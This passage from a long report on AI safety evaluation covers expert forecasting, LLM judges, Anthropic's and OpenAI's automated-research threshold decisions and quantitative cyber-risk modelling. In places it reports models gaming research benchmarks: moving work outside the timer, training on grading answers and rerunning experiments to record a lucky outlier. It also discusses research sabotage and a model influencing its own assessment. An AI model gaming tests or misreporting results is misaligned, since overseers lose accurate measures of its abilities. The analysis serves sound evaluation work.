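| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI improved faster than both groups expected in all four results. This consistency is better evidence of error than any single result, since an event given a 25% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. But the four results are closer to one error than to four, because a forecaster who underestimated general progress would have missed on all of them. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters here, which is some evidence that knowing the subject helped.

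Biologists also underestimated AI progress on a test more closely related to safety. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked specialists when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030, but later testing with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025.

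These records are a reason to distrust experts who say a danger is years away. They are weaker evidence against a panel that judges a finished model, because its members can try the model instead of guessing what someone will build. The panel still has to forecast some things, such as how much the model will improve once outsiders give it new tools. If its members tend to underestimate progress, they will err towards releasing it.

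The institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with known answers and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A developer that picked its panel by forecasting record would therefore get better forecasters, but it would not learn whether to choose people who are more or less worried about catastrophe.

Experts may also judge models less accurately as the models overtake them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Specialists who would get most of these questions wrong may also struggle to tell a correct and dangerous answer from a plausible but useless one. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and specialists can look things up or try a harmless version in the laboratory. But a quick reading of the model's output will become a less reliable test as the gap grows.

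### Whether experts know how well they judge

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. The trial was about productivity, but it is useful here because it compared what skilled people believed about an AI tool with measured times. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task.

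Before they started, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR started a second trial later in 2025, and the early results, reported in February 2026, did not show the slowdown seen in the first trial. For programmers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which also made the trial hard to run.

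A later speed-up does not overturn the first trial's finding about self-assessment. The programmers had years of experience and had just finished the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Their error resembled the young Kahneman's when he assessed officer candidates. The trial covered only sixteen people using one generation of tools, so it cannot show how common such errors are or that people always overrate AI's help.

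Expert red-teamers make a similar judgement when they report how much a model helped them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how its own specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics tested the model manually. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. They may well have been right, but the programmers were wrong when they made the same kind of judgement about how much a model had helped them. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff also rely on this kind of self-report.

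The specialists' other observations are more reliable. They noted that without its outer safeguards the model sometimes volunteered hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. Anyone with clearance can check this in the transcript. A panel should probably give more weight to what red-teamers saw a model do than to their impression of how much it helped, and use an uplift study to measure that help where it can.

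None of this tests whether experts' confidence is well calibrated. People are well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true. A developer could test this by asking its red-teamers, before an uplift study starts, to give a probability for each possible range of results. After a few dozen such predictions, it would know which red-teamers are well calibrated.

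### AI judges trained on expert ratings

Expert time is scarce, and a frontier model can produce more test output in an hour than a panel of experts could read in a year. Developers and testers therefore use language models as judges. A model that could learn to rate as experts do might provide expert judgement at low cost and apply the same standards every time.

FUSE shows what can go wrong without such training. Its AI judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that Jin and colleagues gave a marking guide. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmfulness. But its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harmfulness, so it made the models look harder to misuse, and their answers more dangerous, than the experts thought they were.

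Subtracting a constant would not correct the judge's scores, because the gap between the judge and the experts varies. On resistance, the judge scored 17 points above the experts for conversations it classified as safe and 40 points above them for those it classified as unsafe. If a developer required a score of 70, the judge's average of 82.5 would pass, but the experts' average of 58.7 would not. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. As with the equal-weights formulas, a good ranking is not enough to decide whether to release a particular model.

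Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, try to teach the judge how experts reason. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds a judge in the following steps:

1. Senior experts assess the same AI answers in interviews and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
2. Staff turn the patterns in these interviews into written standards with rating scales.
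3. A largely separate group of experts applies the standards to many answers. Where they keep disagreeing, staff rewrite the standard.
4. Engineers adjust the AI judge until it reproduces the experts' ratings, without changing the standards any further.

They validated the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts who applied the finished standards to new cases had chance-corrected agreement of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the measure. The judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, and it did much better than frontier models without this preparation.

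Those figures are encouraging, but they are not directly comparable, because only one measures agreement beyond chance. F1 also depends on how common each label is, as the R-Judge audit showed. The quality of news sources is also much easier to judge than catastrophic risk, because good standards for it exist and an expert can look up a source.

The method also removes expert disagreement from what the judge learns. A senior expert settles disputed cases, and when experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. This makes sense if the aim is a consistent standard, but in a safety review, the one biologist out of five who finds an answer alarming may have noticed something the others missed. A judge that learns only the consensus will not reproduce that biologist's concern.

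*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) studies how AI judges grade chatbots' replies to people in distress. One GPT, one Claude and one Gemini model each graded the same 3,000 replies, which came from models in all three families. The judges agreed well on whether a conversation contained a crisis (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on whether a reply showed real empathy (0.24).

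One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was much more lenient than the others. It gave its own family's replies an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16. It found failures in 9.7% of crisis replies, compared with 30.8% for the Claude judge. Averaging several judges' scores would reduce the effect of this leniency but not remove it. On crisis handling, Gemini's scores were 1.89 points above those of a human psychologist, so an equal average of three judges would still be about 0.6 points too high from this cause alone.

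Keeman and Keeman then compared the judges with the psychologist on each quality, used the comparison to build a corrected set of scores, and trained a small open model on those scores. The trained judge's overall agreement with the corrected scores rose from 0.64 to 0.75. It caught 92% of crises and tended to raise false alarms, which is the safer error when a human checks the result next. It became slightly worse at grading advice and respect for boundaries.

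The study has serious limits, most of which Keeman and Keeman state. The corrections rest on 173 ratings by one psychologist, who works for their company and helped design the test. The trained judge beats the frontier models partly because the target it had to match already included the corrections. A study with more than one human rater was still under way. FUSE shows the risk of relying on one rater, since a judge trained only on the third expert's ratings would have learned to give low marks.

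Judges like these resemble Goldberg's models of clinicians in that they can remove the variation between a tired expert and a fresh one. But they will repeat any error that the experts share thousands of times. Goldberg could check his models against true diagnoses, whereas Forum AI and the Keemans can check theirs only against more expert opinion.

For now, trained judge models are probably best used to sort transcripts for human experts. A model that leans towards false alarms could screen every transcript and pass the worrying ones to experts, who would also read a random sample of the rest to check for misses. This saves the experts time without giving the model the final verdict.

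### Verdicts without a track record

The studies above each test only part of what a safety panel does. No published study appears to have collected experts' overall verdicts on many models and checked whether the models they judged riskier went on to do more harm. Nor does any appear to have measured how often independent panels reach the same verdict on a release, or how often one panel would repeat its verdict a year later.

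The first gap will be the hardest to close. Suppose a panel estimates a 1% chance of serious harm for each model it approves, but the true chance is 5%. If the models' outcomes are independent, there would still be a 36% chance of no serious harm in 20 releases, compared with 82% if the panel's estimate were right. A record without serious harm would therefore be only about 2.3 times as likely under an accurate estimate as under one that understates the risk fivefold.

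If a panel judges a model too dangerous and the developer withholds it, nobody learns what the model would have done. Harm caused by approved models is easier to study, so developers could start there. After each case, the developer could check every expert's pre-release notes to see who had expected the harm, who had considered and dismissed it, and who had never thought of it. This requires the developer to keep each expert's verdict and reasons, written before the panel's discussion.

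## How Anthropic and OpenAI judged whether models could automate AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether a new model could do enough of its developer's research to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. Anthropic decided in February and again in April that its latest model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI decided in November that one of its models had. All three decisions relied partly on judgement, and the companies explained their reasons in enough detail for outsiders to examine them.

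### Why automated AI research is a danger

If a model could do the work of AI researchers, it could help build a better model, which could help build a still better one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic worries that progress could then become too fast for current ways of assessing and reducing risk. A test that takes three months to build, for example, is little use if a new generation of models arrives every month. Anthropic also treats skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could automate other research and act with little supervision.

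OpenAI describes two further dangers in passages that thezvi quotes. A model that does research could corrupt it, for instance by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about experiments. This may look like ordinary work, and it could make later models less safe if reviewers miss it. Research agents may also have chances to obtain passwords or model weights. In both cases, a mediocre model with wide access could do the same damage as one that can replace a researcher.

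The companies' thresholds differ, and Anthropic changed its own between its two decisions. The OpenAI rows below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4, applied to Claude Opus 4.6 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's automated R&D threshold, applied to Claude Mythos Preview | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace |
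| OpenAI's High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI's Critical | Improve itself through fully automated research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than replacing one beginner, so the February and April verdicts, although both negative, are about different levels of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the threshold now closest in spirit to AI R&D-4 is one about opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview and several earlier models meet that threshold.

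### Claude Opus 4.6: from tests to a survey

Anthropic had built a set of AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that cannot do a short, well-defined research task cannot replace a researcher, so failing these tests shows that it is below the threshold. Passing does not show that a model has crossed it, because a researcher must also choose what to work on and keep a project going for weeks.

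Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a calculation on a chip. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved less than half that speed-up, so anyone who tested it only that way would have greatly underestimated it.

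However, Opus 4.6 narrowly missed a target that should have been easier. Anthropic has an earlier checkpoint for models that can do software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and tests for it with 45 hard problems. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, and the pass mark was 22.5. A formula that counted a model as dangerous only if it passed every test would have cleared Opus 4.6, but one that required it to pass only most of them would not have.

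Anthropic concluded that the saturated tests no longer provided useful evidence. It used neither formula and based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, who may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included people from general research channels and maintenance roles in this one.

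Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's headline result is that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

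Most respondents were doubtful, and staff gave reasons in their comments: the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Yet some had seen it finish a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day with some help. Respondents estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold. It expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers, from most parts of the company. It was unclear whether five out of 16 counted as "many", so people had to interpret the survey results, as they did the test results, to reach a verdict.

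Anthropic said its case for ruling out this capability was more tenuous than any before it, and it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also admitted that staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the testing software and analyse the results. A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment, although Anthropic found no sign of this and did not think the risk was significant here.

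A mistaken judgement would probably have done little harm. Once a model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic must have a certain level of security, which it already had, and make a written case that it has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every more capable model, so that compliance would not depend on such subjective assessments. If experts can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, their judgement matters much less when the developer applies the safeguards as though it has.

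### METR's review

Anthropic repeated its conclusion in a February 2026 risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through automated R&D is very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR mainly criticizes the answers that staff could choose from, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance of crossing the threshold within three months at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic would then have reported a unanimous result, even though a 40% chance is far from very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

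The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and staff read at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR considered the follow-up a minor issue. Staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form, but METR saw nothing in the summaries it read to suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. A more basic problem is that Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers suggested higher risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the apparent risk.

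One of the five also never said directly that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question directly. METR dropped this objection from the final version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

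The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and all had said no from the start, up to about 17% of the whole staff could have held the opposite view, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would fix that, but it would not show whether the staff were right. METR doubts that they were well calibrated, partly because programmers in its own trial misjudged how much AI had helped them. It is especially sceptical when people who have used a model only briefly estimate how much more it could do with better tools.

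METR's two other objections are to Anthropic's argument, and would remain even if the survey were perfect. First, METR argues that AI progress could speed up dramatically before models can fully automate research. For instance, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only set the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, on the assumption that models would automate AI research first. METR thinks this assumption is probably correct, but wants an explicit argument for it. METR is therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation of AI research is enough to consider the risk low.

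METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because by late April the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes and results from monitoring its own pace of progress. This material made the risk look lower, but without the evidence from outside Anthropic, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and rated some of the problems "critical" if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

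Anthropic did not yet have evidence from months of public use when it released the model in February, so METR's agreement supports the verdict more than the way Anthropic reached it. The lack of reports is also better evidence about ordinary research than about secret weapons work, since people who automated secret weapons work would not announce it. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

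### Claude Mythos Preview: a verdict from daily use

By April the tests were even less useful. Some of the scores from Anthropic show how far models had come:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Equivalent in expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, standard scaffold | 190× | 399× | 300× is 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | More than 4× is 4 to 8 hours |
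| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Less than 5.3 is 40 hours |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% is 40 hours |

Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all these tasks, but the compiler score in its table is below the 40-hour mark. The scores also needed interpretation because the model found two new ways to cheat. In the training task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it trained on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded those runs and had people check the best scores.

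The scores did not count towards the verdict. Anthropic says it judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to being able to replace them, especially the senior ones. The judgement came from the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed how research was going. Staff had wide access to the model from 24 February, about six weeks before Anthropic published the verdict.

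Anthropic is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model. It also acknowledges that the basis for it is "inherently difficult" to make clear, since the model does very well at any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test. The model's remaining weaknesses are in the parts of the job that are hardest to score.

Anthropic published three examples of these weaknesses. A user found four errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, and more turned up after the user asked for a thorough check. The model also gave two confident but contradictory answers to a programming question, which a single test then settled. When asked to make a program faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

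Readers can judge each of these failures for themselves, which makes the examples better evidence than an unexplained impression. But Anthropic selected them as representative and easy to share, and didn't report how often such failures happen. Human researchers also make careless mistakes and rerun experiments hoping for a better result. The examples make it plausible that the model falls short of a good researcher, but they don't show by how much.

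External testers made a more systematic comparison by giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same. They also saw Mythos Preview test hypotheses weakly and draw overconfident conclusions. It might have done better with more time to run experiments, but the problem also gave clearer and faster feedback than most research does.

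Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of scaffolding work. This time Anthropic did not follow up, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

If the one person was not also among the four, 5 out of 18 gave answers for Mythos Preview that suggested the old threshold was near or already crossed, compared with 5 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. The share barely changed, although Mythos Preview was far more capable on nearly every test. Staff may have raised their standards as models improved, or the samples may have been too small to detect the change. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the survey to detect when a model crosses the threshold.

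### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic also looked for signs that AI progress was already speeding up. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a model's benchmark scores to produce a single estimate of its general ability, and plotted the estimates for its best models over time. It then fitted two straight lines to the points, one for an earlier period and one for a later period, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

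This was another rule-out test, since AI cannot have accelerated overall progress much if that progress has not accelerated. But progress had accelerated, by a ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic chose as the breakpoint between the lines. The threshold refers to a doubling, but whether a rule with a cutoff ratio of 2 triggered an alarm would have depended on that choice. The estimate for Mythos Preview was also very uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

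A steeper slope does not show that AI caused the acceleration, and Anthropic gives four reasons to think it did not:

- Staff who had made the important advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.
- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it would implicate earlier models and not this one.
- The productivity gains that staff reported were too small to double the pace of progress.
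- Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic says it is also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details would reveal sensitive research. The second is correct but leaves open the most important question, how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. On the fourth, Anthropic admits that it investigated positive claims and so might have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

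The third reason depends on some arithmetic. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four, compared with having no AI at all. Anthropic argues that research also needs computing power for testing ideas at scale, so a fourfold gain in output would less than double the pace of progress. A doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows as a fixed power *e* of research output:

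pace of progress = (productivity gain)^*e*.

If a fortyfold gain is needed to double the pace, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. But if *e* were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore sensitive to *e*, which is hard to measure. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's programmers did, the true speed-up is smaller and the conclusion is more secure.

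thezvi raises another possible explanation for the bend. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the public version of the index, so its line may have steepened partly because it was catching up in resources and capabilities and changing what it focused on. By November the public index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 neck and neck with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If catching up was the main cause, Anthropic's line should now become less steep. If AI research assistance was the main cause, it should stay steep, or steepen further, through models developed after Mythos Preview, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

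### GPT-6.2 Astra: a finding that the model crossed

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for self-improvement. In November it found that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the threshold, but that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at that level that it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model could have reached the threshold earlier.

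OpenAI's system card includes five tests under this heading, in two stages, which thezvi lists:

| Test | Stage | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
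| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build machine-learning models from competition data, ranked against reference solutions |

thezvi describes the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He doubts that the five tests give a good picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough in combination with what staff learn from using the model. This fits OpenAI's framework, which leaves the decision on a threshold to holistic judgement. The scores alone did not fix the verdict.

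They could hardly have done so, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, and the tests measure what a model does by itself on tasks with a clear result. A model could write excellent kernels and still add little if people had to spend hours checking its other work. It could also be a valuable assistant in ways that none of the five tests measures, such as spotting the flaw in a colleague's plan.

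Astra and Sol received different verdicts even though they score almost equally on some broader measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on a demanding coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. thezvi notes that the gap is also very small on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. A rule based on either score would probably have given both models the same verdict, although other tests showed substantial differences between them.

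Sol's low price is a reason not to ignore it. On that benchmark, a company could run five copies of Sol for the cost of one Astra, and many OpenAI employees already use Sol as their default model. A slightly weaker model that everyone uses all day might speed up research more than a stronger one that they use sparingly.

OpenAI released the model despite the finding, but expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. These measures were reasonable, since the danger is greatest where a model works on its developer's own research, and withholding it from customers would do little to reduce that danger. A High verdict was therefore less of a burden on OpenAI than it might seem. A company may find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequence is more monitoring rather than the loss of a product.

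### Why the verdicts are hard to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic used different thresholds, so their judgements don't show that OpenAI was more candid or that its model was better at research. A model can be as useful as a very good assistant for every researcher and still be far from replacing them all, so GPT-6.2 Astra could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The same may have been true of Mythos Preview. If it really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, that seems like more help than one assistant would give, although OpenAI's baseline is 2024 and Anthropic's staff compared their productivity with having no AI.

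The different thresholds also explain why the companies drew different conclusions from similar tests. Both asked models to write faster kernels and speed up the training of a language model. Anthropic no longer found success on such tasks informative, because a model can succeed at them and still be unable to run a research project. OpenAI took success as evidence that a model had crossed the company's threshold, because debugging code and writing kernels are much of what a research engineer's assistant would do.

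Anthropic's experience reveals a weakness in one kind of rule. Its tests could show that a weak model was below the threshold, but not whether a strong one had crossed it, so the company fell back on judgement just as the models were becoming more dangerous. A supporter of fixed rules could reply that Anthropic chose the wrong default, and could have decided in advance that any model the tests could not rule out would count as having crossed the threshold until someone showed otherwise. Experts would still weigh the other evidence, but they would need a strong case to declare the model below the threshold, and "unlikely, less than 50%" would not be enough. Such a rule would sometimes impose safeguards too early, which is a minor drawback if the safeguards are a written report and security that the company already has.

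Outsiders can also find fault with Anthropic's first verdict more easily than with its second. METR could criticise the first in detail because it rested on a survey, with a question, a set of answers and a number of participants. The second depends on one officer's impression of how the work was going. That impression may well be more accurate than the survey, since it draws on hundreds of people's experience with real research, but it gives a reviewer much less to check. Anthropic could have improved this with little effort by asking staff to log a random sample of the research tasks they gave the model and whether it completed them. The judgement would still be holistic, but outsiders could see how often the model failed, in addition to reading three examples.

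It would be simple to find out whether the companies disagree about the evidence or only about where to set the threshold. Anthropic could publish a judgement on whether its latest model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI could publish one on whether GPT-6.2 Astra could replace its research staff or double the pace of progress. Each company already has most of the evidence it would need.

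## Whether scores can be turned into probabilities of harm

A safety verdict depends on how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and a benchmark score gives neither. A model that solves 60% of hacking puzzles in a test is presumably more dangerous than one that solves 20%, but neither figure is the probability of anything outside the test. If a developer could convert its scores into expected deaths or dollars of damage, it could compare the result with a fixed limit. The US aviation regulator sets a limit like this, requiring that failures which would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

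For common harms, converting a score into a probability can be fairly simple. Yu and colleagues combine a benchmark's failure rate, an estimate of how often the problem comes up in real use, and the typical cost of a failure. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed, and a medium-sized platform would face costs of around $10,000 a year. The conversion is harder for a cyber attack or an engineered pathogen, because there are many steps between the model's answer and the harm, and few records of how often each step succeeds.

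### Splitting a harm into steps

SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, proposes estimating these steps one at a time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose some scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
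3. Estimate all of these for a world without useful AI, from past incidents and crime statistics.
4. Match each quantity to a benchmark with relevant tasks.
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an expected annual damage, with a range of uncertainty.

The following example uses invented numbers for a ransomware scenario. Each probability assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the steps before it.

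| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Step 1: getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Step 2: running malware there | 25% | 35% |
| Step 3: locking the victim's files | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **6** | **21** |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$12 million** | **$42 million** |

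The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 3% without AI and 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50 = 7% with it. AI raises the chance of success at each step by only ten percentage points, but the expected damage is 3.5 times as high.

### A pilot with one step

The fifth stage of the procedure is the hardest, because no data connect benchmark scores to real attacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried it on a single step of an attack. In the scenario, a cybercrime group has used targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

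The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve.

The organisers used an expert elicitation method called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about a task and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers average their final estimates. The discussion can change an estimate a lot. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30%.

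Of the 20 experts invited, seven completed every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of those for misinterpreting the questions. The remaining five estimated that the AI models of late 2024 would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks.

Much of that range comes from a disagreement between the experts' two discussion groups. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought real malware work is much messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the second task, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in the first group and from 27% to 28% in the second. The experts talked only within their own group, so part of the gap may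 come from who happened to be in each.

The groups' underlying disagreement was about whether the benchmark is valid for this purpose. Murray and colleagues conclude that more capture-the-flag tasks would not resolve this disagreement, but that uplift studies could. The pilot at least showed what the experts disagreed about, which a vote on whether the model was "high risk" might not have shown.

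### Nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI and its collaborators then applied the full procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, then revise these 50 estimates after a discussion led by superforecasters. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

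This takes experts weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts for the other eight scenarios. They compared its answers with the human experts' answers on the ransomware scenario. The probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

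The AI models available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a statistical artefact. Some estimates for a world without AI had a long tail of very high values, which raised their average. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average could fall even when they expected AI to make little difference, and the final ratios alone could give the misleading impression that AI protects against state espionage.

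The human experts also had trouble with uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, and the correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had ignored the starting figure.

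The models also assume that attackers can get past all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. The models do not treat extreme losses separately, although a few very destructive attacks could account for much of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the numbers can help set priorities, such as which step of an attack to defend first.

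### How small disagreements multiply

Suppose two experts estimate the quantities in the "with AI" column of the invented example, and the second expert's estimate of each is 1.5 times the first's.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 240 | 360 |
| Step 1 | 32% | 48% |
| Step 2 | 28% | 42% |
| Step 3 | 40% | 60% |
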